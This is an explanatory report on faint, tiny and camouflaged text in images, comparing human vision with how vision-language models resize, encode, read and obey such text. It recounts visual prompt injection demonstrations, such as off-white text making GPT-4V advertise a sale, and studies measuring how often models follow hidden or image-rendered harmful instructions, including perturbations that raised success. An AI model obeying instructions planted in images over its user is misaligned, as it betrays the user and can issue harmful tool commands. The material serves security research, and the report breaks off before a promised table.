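# Faint, tiny and camouflaged text in images: what people and vision-language models each read

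## What low-visibility text is, and how people and models take in an image

Low-visibility text is writing in an image that people have trouble noticing because of its colour, size, opacity or surroundings. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions, can sometimes read such writing and act on it while the person who supplied the image notices nothing odd. Conversely, people can make out words formed by broad areas of light and dark in some illusion images, while strong models report that the words are absent.

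An early public example dates from 14 October 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, uploaded what looked like an empty white square and asked the model what the image said. GPT-4V replied that it did not know, and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora had a 10% off sale. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) explained in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* that the square contained an instruction to give that answer, written in off-white text on a white background. Goodside, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, described the image as an unobtrusive web background. This technique is usually called visual prompt injection, in which a third party places an instruction in an image so that a model obeys it instead of the user.

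Daniel Feldman put a similar hidden instruction in a résumé, and GPT-4V again followed it. This did not work every time, and Feldman found that success depended on exactly where the words were placed, according to The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image*. Both demonstrations were screenshots of single conversations, so they show that GPT-4V could follow hidden instructions but give little evidence of how often it did.

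Whether a model obeys faint text in an image depends heavily on the model. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions into images and measured the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model did what the embedded text asked (here, issuing a harmful command to a software tool). With the writing at full contrast, the rate was 47% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the writing nearly matched the colour of the page, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only to 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Goodside's harmless version might still work on the two models that scored 0%, because a harmful tool command is much harder to elicit than a remark about a shop. Even so, these results make it unsafe to assume that his 2023 screenshot describes models in general.

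### From image file to tokens

A language model works on tokens, numerical vectors that ordinarily stand for short pieces of text. To convert an image to this format, software first decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. It shrinks the grid if the image exceeds the model's limits, or divides it into tiles, and then cuts the result into small square patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. A last step usually merges neighbouring vectors and converts them into tokens, which join the words of the user's question in a single sequence.

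*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's open model Gemma 3 compresses an image. The encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging over blocks of four by four patches leaves 256 tokens, so each token covers a square 56 pixels on a side, enough room for about three lines of small print. The averaging acts on the encoder's vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and not on the raw pixels, so it does not simply blur the letters. But any information the model uses about a letter's strokes has to be contained in those 256 tokens.

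*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) sorts model designs into three families. Early models such as LLaVA 1.5 and BLIP-2 resample every image to one fixed size, which discards detail before any reasoning starts; the original LLaVA worked from 224 × 224 pixels, according to *ERASE* (2026). Tiling models process local crops alongside a small thumbnail of the whole image, and they lose information where the crops meet. In the typical arrangement that *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes, the encoder handles each tile (448 × 448 pixels, say) independently, so a word that straddles two tiles reaches the language model in two separately encoded pieces. Native-resolution models accept images at their own size but use many tokens for large ones. *ERASE* estimates that a 2K image needs about 3,000 tokens and a 4K image about 16,000.

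Commercial services therefore limit how many tokens an image can use. Claude models use one token for each block of 28 × 28 pixels and cap an image at 1,568 tokens, or 4,784 for Claude 4.7 and later, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075 × 1520 pixels, which is within the standard limit on side length, but the service still shrinks it to 924 × 1307 because it would exceed the 1,568-token cap, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. Google sets its limits directly in tokens, and its *Media resolution* lists budgets from about 280 to 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, with 1,120 as the default.

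OpenAI's recent models divide images into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at its original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and the service rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches. The "low" detail setting shrinks images to fit within 512 × 512 pixels. The older GPT-4o, at its higher detail setting, shrinks an image to fit a 2,048-pixel square, then shrinks it again until the shorter side is at most 768 pixels, before counting tiles.

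Applied to one case, these rules produce very different inputs. Take a 4K screenshot, 3840 × 2160 pixels, containing letters 12 pixels tall:

| Model and setting | Image after resizing | Height of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3840 × 2160 | 12 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 8 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 4.6 pixels |
| GPT-4o, high detail | 1365 × 768 | 4.3 pixels |
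| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 1.6 pixels |

A letter 1.6 pixels tall has lost its shape. Anthropic warns developers that resizing can make text less legible, and OpenAI advises them to enlarge small text. A person checking an image may not see the same copy that the model receives. They may open the original file and read a line that resizing has made illegible in the model's copy, or glance at a preview in a chat window and miss a line that the model receives at full size. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, Anthropic's service rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools, so developers have to shrink them in their own code.

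Some products also run optical character recognition (OCR) software as a separate step, which converts the letters in an image into ordinary text. That text can go to a filter, to the model, or to both. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a filter that ran images through an OCR tool and computed moderation scores on the words it found, in addition to the model's own processing of the image. The filter looked for content that violated OpenAI's policies, and a sentence about a cosmetics sale doesn't violate them.

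PDF files are handled differently. Anthropic turns each page into an image and supplies the page's extracted text alongside it, and Google's token budgets for PDFs also include an allowance for "native text". The model then has a pixel channel, the picture of the page, and a text channel, the characters stored in the file. Colour and size don't affect the text channel, so white writing on a white page comes through it as clearly as the headline does. A model that repeats such writing may not have read it from the image. Outsiders cannot always tell which route a product uses, a problem that comes up again with screenshots in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

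### How a person takes in the same image

For a person, a letter's legibility depends on the angle it covers at the eye, which grows as they lean in and shrinks as they step back. The nearest equivalent for a model is resizing, which happens once, by a rule the model doesn't control, before it processes the image.

People also see sharply only in the middle of their visual field. This area spans about 2 degrees, which fits one short word at normal size and distance, according to *Predictive modeling of parafoveal information processing during reading*. On a screen 60 centimetres away, it covers about 2 centimetres. People therefore read in quick jumps and brief stops, and they take in information during the stops. At each stop, a reader uses text from roughly 15 letters ahead and 3 letters behind, according to *Linked linear mixed models*, a study of eye movements in natural reading. Readers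 choose the next stop partly by guessing where they will find the most new information for the least movement, according to *Saccade length consistency during reading and shape-scanning*. They therefore have little reason to look at a margin that appears blank.

Outside the sharp patch, clutter is often the bigger obstacle. Nearby objects can make a letter hard to identify even when it would be readable alone, an effect called crowding. *The role of visual crowding in eye movements during reading* gives the standard rule of thumb, Bouma's law, under which a letter needs clear space around it equal to about half its distance from the point of gaze. A letter 10 centimetres from where someone is looking on that same screen needs about 5 centimetres of clearance. Crowding also occurs close to the centre of gaze, and *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* treats reading as the prime example.

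A standard vision encoder takes in every patch of an image at the same resolution, whatever it contains, so it has no equivalent of a person's centre of gaze. Some newer designs give more tokens to regions that look complex or relevant, which *Can't Find Waldo* cautions may make them sensitive to layout and position. Position can also affect what a model does with text even when every patch goes in. In Chen and colleagues' tests, moving the instruction from the top of the image to the centre cut GPT-5.5's attack success rate from 47% to 0%. Those figures don't show whether the model failed to read the text at the centre or read it and carried on with its task.

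### Putting a number on faintness

The most common measure of how far text stands out from its background comes from web accessibility. The World Wide Web Consortium, or W3C, which publishes the standards for web pages, defines the contrast ratio of two colours as

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour, and L2 is that of the darker colour. Relative luminance is brightness on a scale from 0 for the darkest black to 1 for the lightest white. To calculate it for a pixel, one divides the red, green and blue values by 255, corrects each for the way screens encode brightness, and adds the results with weights of 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722, since green contributes most to perceived brightness and blue least. For all but very dark values, the correction in W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* is to add 0.055, divide by 1.055 and raise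 the result to the power 2.4.

Suppose the background is pure white, with all three values at 255, and the letters are one step darker, at 254. White has a luminance of 1. For the letters, 254/255 is 0.9961, which the correction lowers to about 0.991. The three weights sum to 1, so the grey's luminance is also about 0.991. The contrast ratio is then 1.05 / 1.041, or about 1.01:1, compared with the maximum of 21:1 for black on white. The accessibility check for ordinary text requires at least 4.5:1, so grey text on a white page can be no lighter than about 118.

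A decoder reads pixel values of 254 and 255 as different numbers, and the difference reaches the encoder if the file format preserves it. Whether the encoder responds to such a small difference has to be measured. The contrast ratio is also a limited guide to what people can see. W3C chose 4.5:1 so that people can read text without strain, and plenty of text below that ratio is still easy to see. The formula also ignores letter size and viewing distance, both of which considerably affect measured contrast sensitivity, and it assumes a single background colour, which a photograph does not have.

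### Four ways to miss a line of text

People can overlook text because it is faint, too small, or lost in clutter. Even black letters on white can be too small for the eye to resolve at a given distance. Zooming in fixes this, whereas faint text may need more contrast. Text lost in clutter would be obvious on a blank page, but surrounding edges and textures break up its letters. Neither a high contrast ratio nor a large font guarantees that people will notice text.

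In the remaining case, the text is in plain view. It is dark, large and well separated from its surroundings, but the person never looks at it because the task drew their eyes elsewhere. A line at the foot of a long form can be missed this way. Someone who looks straight at it reads it easily, so it would count as perfectly visible in a test where people know where to look.

These conditions affect people and models to different degrees. Whether a model can read small text depends on how the image is resized, and the encoder processes text even if no person looks at it. Faint and cluttered text can be hard for both people and models to read. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that blending words further into a picture hides them from people but can also stop the model from reading and following them.

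### Noticing, reading and obeying

Studies of low-visibility text often fail to distinguish between a person noticing the text, a model reading it, and a model obeying it. Each needs its own test. To find out whether people notice the text, researchers have to show them the image, ideally while they are busy with something else. To test whether a model can read the text, researchers can ask it to transcribe the image. To test whether the model obeys the text, they have to ask it for something different and check whether it still does what the text says.

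Goodside's screenshot is direct evidence that GPT-4V obeyed the text in the image. It also suggests that the model read the text, since it is unlikely to have mentioned Sephora by chance. The screenshot's only evidence about whether people notice the text is the impression of whoever looked at the square. The Decoder stated flatly that people cannot see the text, but cited no test with viewers.

A model that obeys an instruction in an image must have read it, but a model can also read an instruction without obeying it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a small trial with pictures of a tiger, some of which contained a written instruction. Every model tested could report the words when asked, but only the larger ones followed them. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models given documents as page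 images often transcribed a planted command, and identified it as a command, without carrying it out. Models carried out such commands more often when the user authorised them, although the pages had not changed. Chen and colleagues' zero attack success rates for near-page-colour text could therefore mean that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed to read the text, or that they read it but gave it less weight than bold black type.

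### Pixel noise is something else

Low-visibility text differs from adversarial noise, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that an attacker computes to push a model towards a chosen output. The two are easy to confuse because both can leave a picture looking untouched. But adversarial noise contains no letters to read, even when it is enlarged or its contrast is raised, because it exploits the internal calculations of a particular network.

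Noise and written instructions also differ in how well they transfer from one model to another. Noise can be very effective against a model whose internals the attacker knows. But when Chen and colleagues tried two noise attacks computed on other models, they succeeded 0% of the time on every open-weight and commercial model in the comparison. Older methods that write the instruction into the image did a little better in the same tests, with a best result of 18% on a commercial model. One likely reason is that developers train all these models to read, so the letters don't have to be tailored to a particular network.

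## Human and model vision measured with the same methods

To measure how faint a pattern people can see, vision scientists usually use gratings, which are evenly spaced light and dark bars. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark pairs, or cycles, in one degree of the viewer's visual field, so thinner bars have a higher frequency. The classic measurements come from Campbell and Robson's *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (1968). Campbell and Robson, who were the only subjects, viewed gratings on a cathode-ray tube and adjusted the contrast of each one until they could barely detect the bars. The contrast at that point is the detection threshold, and one divided by the threshold is the contrast sensitivity. Someone who can just detect a grating at 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100.

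The human contrast sensitivity function, which is sensitivity plotted against spatial frequency, is hump-shaped. Campbell and Robson found the peak at 4 cycles per degree, with lower sensitivity to both coarser and finer bars. Other papers give slightly different figures, often 4 to 6 cycles per degree. Individual peaks vary between 2 and 6, according to *Beauty and the beholder*. The curve also depends on viewing conditions. In Campbell and Robson's data, a larger grating raised sensitivity to coarse bars, and dim light lowered the whole curve and moved it towards coarser patterns.

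These percentages are on a different scale from the web's contrast ratio. For letters on a plain background, researchers usually divide the difference in luminance by the luminance of the background, while for gratings they divide it by the sum of the lightest and darkest values, as *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough* (2026) explains. Text one step darker than a pure white page has a contrast ratio of about 1.01:1, which is 0.9% on the letter scale and 0.45% on the grating scale. In bright light, Campbell and Robson could detect gratings near the peak at less than 1%. So the faintest grey an ordinary image file can hold is close to the limit of human vision, and large shapes in that grey might be just visible on a good screen.

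Detecting a pattern takes much less contrast than making out its shape. Campbell and Robson also tested bars with sharp edges, which looked identical to soft-edged ones near the detection threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, the contrast had to be about 40 times the threshold before subjects could tell the two apart. Letters are more complicated than bars, but the result suggests that people can notice faint text at a much lower contrast than they need to read it.

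### How small a letter people can read

A person with normal vision can read letters on an optician's chart that are 5 minutes of arc tall, with strokes 1 minute wide. A minute is one sixtieth of a degree. A stroke and the gap beside it make one cycle of 2 minutes, or 30 cycles per degree. This is far down the high-frequency side of the contrast sensitivity function, where people need nearly full contrast to see anything. *The Biophysics of Visual Edge Detection* notes that the curve's end point coincides with visual acuity.

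The same arithmetic gives a rough best size for faint text. At 4 cycles per degree, a letter with the same proportions would be 37.5 minutes of arc tall, or 6.5 millimetres when viewed from 60 centimetres, which is the size of a headline. Faint letters smaller than this are harder to see, even if their colour is the same.

Fluent reading requires larger letters than those a person can just identify in an acuity test. Chung, Mansfield and Legge (1998), in *Psychophysics of reading. XVIII. The effect of print size on reading speed*, estimated the critical print size, below which reading speed drops sharply, at 0.16 degrees, or about 10 minutes of arc, at the centre of gaze. *How to design font size for older adults* gives a range of 9 to 18 minutes, depending on the reader, the font and the method. Legge and Bigelow (2011), in *Does print size matter for reading?*, conclude that these properties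 of vision are the main constraint on commonly used print sizes. Text near the acuity limit is therefore unusual, and people can decipher it only slowly.

The print size needed for reading grows quickly away from the centre of gaze. Chung and colleagues found a critical print size of 2.22 degrees at 20 degrees from the centre. On a screen 60 centimetres away, text 22 centimetres from where the person is looking would need letters more than 2 centimetres tall. Even with letters that large, the maximum reading speed fell from 807 words per minute at the centre of gaze to 135 at 20 degrees.

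Size and contrast also interact. Legge and Cheung (2004), in *Psychophysics of reading*, report that readers need more contrast near the critical print size than for larger text, and larger letters when contrast is low. Text that is both slightly small and slightly faint can therefore be illegible even if neither property would be a problem alone, and a study that varies only one of them will miss this effect.

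### Six-pixel type on an ordinary screen

Suppose a screenshot contains 6-pixel type, and a person views it on a screen with 96 pixels per inch from 60 centimetres away. The lower-case letters without ascenders, such as x, are about half the type size, so they are 3 pixels tall. Each pixel measures 0.265 millimetres, which makes the letters 0.79 millimetres tall. For small angles, the angle in minutes of arc is

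3438 × height / distance

which here gives 3438 × 0.79 / 600, or about 4.5 minutes. That is just under the standard acuity limit and about half the critical print size. A reader with good eyes who knows where to look might make out some of the words.

The result changes with the display and with what the viewer does:

| How the person views the screenshot | Height of lower-case letters |
|---|---|
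| 96 pixels per inch, from 60 cm | 4.5 minutes |
| Same screen, zoomed to 200% or viewed from 30 cm | 9.1 minutes |
| Same screen, zoomed to 400% | 18.2 minutes |
| 192 pixels per inch, one screen pixel per image pixel | 2.3 minutes |
| 192 pixels per inch, with the image scaled up to the usual size | 4.5 minutes |

A denser display can thus make the text harder to read if the software doesn't compensate. On a web page, a denser display usually makes small type clearer, because the browser redraws the letters with more pixels. A screenshot has a fixed number of pixels, and zooming in only enlarges them. At 400%, the letters are big enough to read fluently, but they are still only three pixels high, which is barely enough to tell an e from an o.

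None of this affects a model, which receives the same file in all five cases. The text a model can read depends on how many pixels remain after the service resizes the image. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested this by giving two Claude models printed codes at two resolution settings, one of which kept 1.74 times as many pixels per side for large images. If resizing alone set the limit, the smallest readable text should have been 1.74 times as large at the lower setting. On the largest images, it was 1.73 times as large for one model and 1.78 for the other. On images about half as wide, both ratios were about 1.55, so resizing explains much of the limit but not all of it.

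How pixels are divided into patches also matters. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to report an object's colour, although the colour was visible in the image it received. The model succeeded when the researchers enlarged the same region eightfold per side. Enlarging added no information, but it spread the existing pixels over many more patches. Zooming in can therefore help both people and models see the same detail, though for different reasons.

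### Asking models whether they see a pattern

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted the human contrast test for models. They replaced gratings with band-passed noise, which is random texture filtered to a narrow range of spatial frequencies. They treated each 256 × 256 pixel image as 4 × 4 degrees of visual field, or 64 pixels per degree, and tested frequencies up to 32 cycles per degree. At that frequency a cycle is 2 pixels wide, the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold.

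At each frequency, they used 160 contrast levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.8, and asked the model whether the image contained a pattern. They worded the question in 25 ways: ten with different nouns for "pattern", ten with different words for "visible", and five with a different word order. With ten images for every combination of contrast level and wording, each model answered 40,000 yes-or-no questions per frequency.

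For each frequency and wording, they then fitted a Weibull function, an S-shaped curve that is standard in human vision research:

P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

P(c) is the share of "yes" answers at contrast c, α sets where the curve rises, and β sets how steeply. The threshold is the contrast at which P(c) reaches 50%, or α × (ln 2)^(1/β). For example, if α is 0.10 and β is 2, the threshold is 0.083 and the sensitivity is 12. Averaging over the 25 wordings gave one contrast sensitivity function per model.

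The researchers compared these with a standard human curve using correlation and root-mean-square error. Correlation measures whether a model's sensitivity rises and falls at the same frequencies as a person's, with 1 as a perfect match. Root-mean-square error measures how far apart the two curves are in absolute terms, so lower is better.

| Model | Correlation with human curve | Error |
|---|---|---|
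| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma 8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

No model matched the human curve in both shape and scale. The two models with the most human-like shape had the largest errors, and LLaVA, which had the smallest error, had only a moderate correlation. Larger models were not consistently closer to people, since the correlation was higher for the larger InternVL2.5 but much lower for the larger Qwen. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. Seven of the eight errors fall between 125 and 132. A model with almost no sensitivity would have an error about as large as the human curve, so this clustering probably means that most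 models were far less sensitive than people near the human peak.

If the same held for writing, people would see large, faint letters more easily than these models would, while some models might see thin, faint strokes better than people. But the comparison depends on assuming 64 pixels per degree, because a model has no viewing distance. A different assumption would shift the model's curve along the frequency axis relative to the human one, changing the correlation and the frequencies at which the model appears more or less sensitive.

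The wording of the question also affected the results. The InternVL2.5 models changed their answers most from one wording to another, and LLaVA's were among the most stable. *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models* (2025), an earlier and shorter paper by Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues from the same group, reports correlations with human vision calculated in two ways. Averaging the curves from all 25 wordings first gave a correlation of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 0.70 for LLaVA. Calculating the correlation for each wording and then averaging gave −0.24 for both. A few wordings that produce very high sensitivities can dominate an average curve. The correlations in the later paper also come from averaged curves, so they may not describe how a model responds to any one question.

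Some of this instability may have little to do with vision. The nouns included "noise", "design", "motif" and "composition", and a person who saw faint noise could truthfully answer that the image contained no motif. The Weibull function also assumes that a model never says "yes" to a blank image, since P(c) is zero at zero contrast. A model that tends to say "yes" could therefore appear more sensitive than it is. Experiments with people often avoid this problem by showing two images and asking which one contains the pattern.

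Still, the curves seem to capture something about how the models process images. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested two InternVL3 models on ordinary photographs, removing one band of frequencies at a time while keeping the total distortion constant. Each model's accuracy at naming the objects fell most when they removed the frequencies to which it had been most sensitive. Adding noise at those frequencies had a similar effect.

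For people, there is a known link between such curves and reading. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), which tested 14 people and 76 neural networks, reports that people recognise everyday objects using the same narrow band of frequencies that earlier research had found for letters and gratings. Nobody has established such a link for vision-language models, which have had extensive training on text and hardly any on faint noise. The eight models were also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and all predate the current commercial systems.

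### Comparing encoders with human detection data

Researchers can avoid the wording problem by examining the vision encoder's vectors directly instead of asking questions. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 45 models in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*. They gave each encoder a pair of images, such as a plain grey field and the same field with a faint grating patch, and measured the angle between the two vectors on a scale from 0 (the same output for both images) to 1. If an encoder had human-like limits, this difference would be equally small for every pattern that people can only just detect.

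No encoder behaved this way. Some, including DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, were most sensitive to middle frequencies, as people are. OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, responded erratically across frequencies. The OpenCLIP result matters more here because many vision-language models use caption-trained encoders. For some encoders, most patterns that people could just barely see left the output unchanged.

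The encoders resembled people more closely in a test of masking, which measures how well a pattern can be detected against a striped or noisy background. As the background became stronger, the contrast that DINOv2 and OpenCLIP needed to detect the pattern rose at roughly the same rate as it did for people. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because training photographs are full of overlapping textures but contain few barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds. If this carries over to text, people and models should have similar trouble with words in a busy photograph and differ more in how well they read faint words on a blank page.

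Cai and colleagues tested very low contrasts by modifying the encoders to accept finer gradations of brightness than the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Rounding to 256 levels often introduces errors larger than the human detection threshold. Deployed models normally receive the rounded image, so the file format also limits how faint a contrast they can detect.

Colour is another way to make text blend in. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared about 50 encoders with data on the smallest colour differences people can see. For each of 18 reference colours, they took 500 similar shades, 250 of which people cannot tell apart from the reference, and checked whether those were the 250 shades the encoder placed closest to it. The best encoder had an overlap score of about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude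 that encoders and people have very different colour thresholds, but choosing 250 shades at random would give a score of about 0.33. A best score below chance suggests a problem with the measure or with the paper's description of it, so the result is weak evidence of how well models see text that differs from its background only in hue.

Encoder measurements can also be a poor guide to what a complete model reads. Cai and colleagues found that encoders lose sensitivity in dark images faster than people do, but in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025), most models still detected near-black writing on black. A small change in an encoder's output may be enough for a language model that has learned to recognize letters.

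### The same text shown to people and to models

No published study appears to have measured legibility thresholds for both people and current models on the same faint or tiny text. A legibility threshold is the contrast or size at which a person or model reads the text correctly at a stated rate. Researchers have either measured only people or only models and assumed the result for the other, or tested both on a different kind of image.

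*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts* calls its faint text "nearly imperceptible to humans" but reports no measurements from people. One condition used off-white text on white, with a contrast ratio of about 1.04:1. On the scale used for letters, this is a contrast of about 4%, several times the human threshold for coarse gratings. People might well overlook the text on a busy page, but they could probably read it if the letters were large and they looked straight at them.

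On a rough comparison, people and models seem to have similar size limits for crisp black letters that reach the model at full size. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) gave models computer-generated versions of the optician's chart, and most of the current ones read at least 90% of the characters correctly down to a height of about 5 pixels. The study did not test people on the charts, but Cai and colleagues treat 60 pixels per degree as typical of a modern monitor. At that density each pixel covers 1 minute of arc, so a 5-pixel letter is 5 minutes tall, which is the standard human limit. On the 96-pixel-per-inch screen at 60 centimetres, the same letter would be 7.6 minutes tall and easier for a person to read. A person can also zoom in to read letters too small for the unaided eye. There are no comparable figures for faint text.

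Tests designed for human eyes can measure something else when a model takes them. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on charts that show the letter E in different sizes and require the reader to say which way each one points. In the products' fast modes, accuracy ranged from 43% for Gemini to 97% for GPT. When a person makes errors on such a chart, the letters are usually too small for them. But Claude's fast mode got every letter wrong, including the largest, on a chart where every E pointed up, and every letter right on a chart where they all pointed down, so small size cannot explain its errors. Wording also affected accuracy in this study. Explaining how to work out the direction raised Grok's fast-mode accuracy by 25 percentage points and lowered Claude's by 8. The study had no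 human participants.

The closest paired tests use camouflaged words or optical illusions. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), ten people read 99.7% of the words drawn in fine outline at 512 × 512 pixels and none at 64 × 64, so shrinking an image can erase text for people as well. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025), four participants told to look for hidden words identified about 98% of those formed by differences in brightness. Participants without that hint did noticeably worse at recognising harmful posts.

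## Tests of how small or degraded text can be before models miss it

Text can be too small for a model to read, as well as for a person. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) wrote 1,000 harmful requests in black on white images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, using twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. They gave each image to four models with a neutral instruction to follow the text. GPT-4o counted a reply as a success if it contained anything useful to someone with harmful intent, even alongside warnings. Unlike in Goodside's demonstration, the user asks the model to follow the text in the image, so the model has no other task.

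| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Same requests as ordinary text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

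The success rate rises steeply as letters grow to 8 or 10 pixels, then levels off. Mistral-Large-3 shows this most clearly because it complied most often. Its rate rose from 15% to 68% when the letters were two pixels larger. GPT-4o's rate stayed below 8% at every size, although it complied with 36% of the same requests when they were sent as ordinary text. Since larger letters didn't help, most of its failures above 10 pixels were probably refusals rather than reading errors.

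In a follow-up test in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) picked 50 requests that GPT-4o and Claude had both answered as ordinary text but not as degraded images. Reading was the main problem at 6 pixels, where GPT-4o reported that it could not read 35 of the requests and refused 10. GPT-4o may also have received smaller letters than the other models, since its high-detail setting would shrink these images by a quarter, turning 6-pixel type into 4.5-pixel type.

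### Blur, rotation and lower contrast

Balakrishnan and colleagues also degraded the 20-pixel images in several ways:

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Half contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
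| Rotated 30 degrees | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotated 90 degrees | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |

Qwen3-VL-4B scored 43.4% on the unchanged images here and 48.2% on 20-pixel text in the font-size test, which gives some idea of how much these scores vary by chance. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, and halving the contrast changed scores by only a few points.

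Half contrast is also a mild test. Halving the difference in pixel values between black and white still leaves a contrast ratio of roughly 4:1 to 6:1, depending on whether only the letters change or the page darkens too. People can easily read such text, so the result doesn't show whether models can read text faint enough for people to overlook.

Heavy blur reduced success for all four models. Rotation roughly halved it for Mistral-Large-3, Qwen3-VL-4B and Claude. Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3% at 30 degrees, although the paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, but it was only 6% without rotation.

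### Predicting success from embedding distance

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict these results without querying the model under attack. They used two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which turn both images and text into vectors and give similar vectors to items with similar content. For each request, they took the vector of the image and the vector of the same words as ordinary text, scaled both to length 1, and measured the distance between them:

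d = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they are identical and about 1.41 if they are at right angles, which suggests unrelated content. As the letters grew from 6 to 28 pixels, JinaCLIP's vectors for the image of the words and for the words themselves moved closer together. Their average distance fell from 1.265 to 1.090, equivalent to the cosine rising from about 0.20 to about 0.41.

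Across the twelve font sizes, attack success tended to be higher when the average distance was shorter, with correlations ranging from −0.71 to −0.80 for JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Most correlations across the degraded images were similarly strong.

These correlations are based on only twelve averages each, and the 6-pixel result has a large influence. For Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the correlation is −0.90 with all twelve sizes but −0.59 without the smallest. JinaCLIP's distance also fell more between 10 and 28 pixels, where success barely changed, than between 6 and 10 pixels, where success rose sharply. Adding random noise to the 20-pixel images shortened the distance slightly without raising success for any model. So the measure is good at identifying text that is close to illegible, but it does little to predict which of two legible images a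 model is more likely to follow.

The follow-up tested whether distance has a causal effect. Balakrishnan and Mendapara made small changes to the 50 degraded images to bring their vectors closer to those of the words. For the 6-pixel images, GPT-4o's reports of unreadable text fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28 and it complied only once. On heavily blurred images, Claude's success rate rose from 0% to 28%. Shortening the distance seems to make text easier for models to read, but how a model responds to the text it reads depends on its safety training. For Mistral-Large-3, the same changes sometimes lowered success.

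### The smallest letters current models can read

The study of harmful requests measured legibility only indirectly, and newer models have since replaced most of the four it tested. Vohra and Xu tested reading more directly in seven newer models, using the same test that compared Claude's two resolution settings. Each image showed a random five-character code in black on a small white label, and only a fully correct reading counted. The capitals were 4 to 128 pixels tall, on plain grey backgrounds of four sizes. A thick red ring marked the label, so the test doesn't show whether a model would notice such tiny text without a cue.

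The table gives each model's legibility threshold, the text height at which it read half the codes correctly, for three of the backgrounds. The last row gives the calculated threshold for a person with standard acuity who views the whole image from 60 centimetres away on a 1920 × 1080 screen with 96 pixels per inch.

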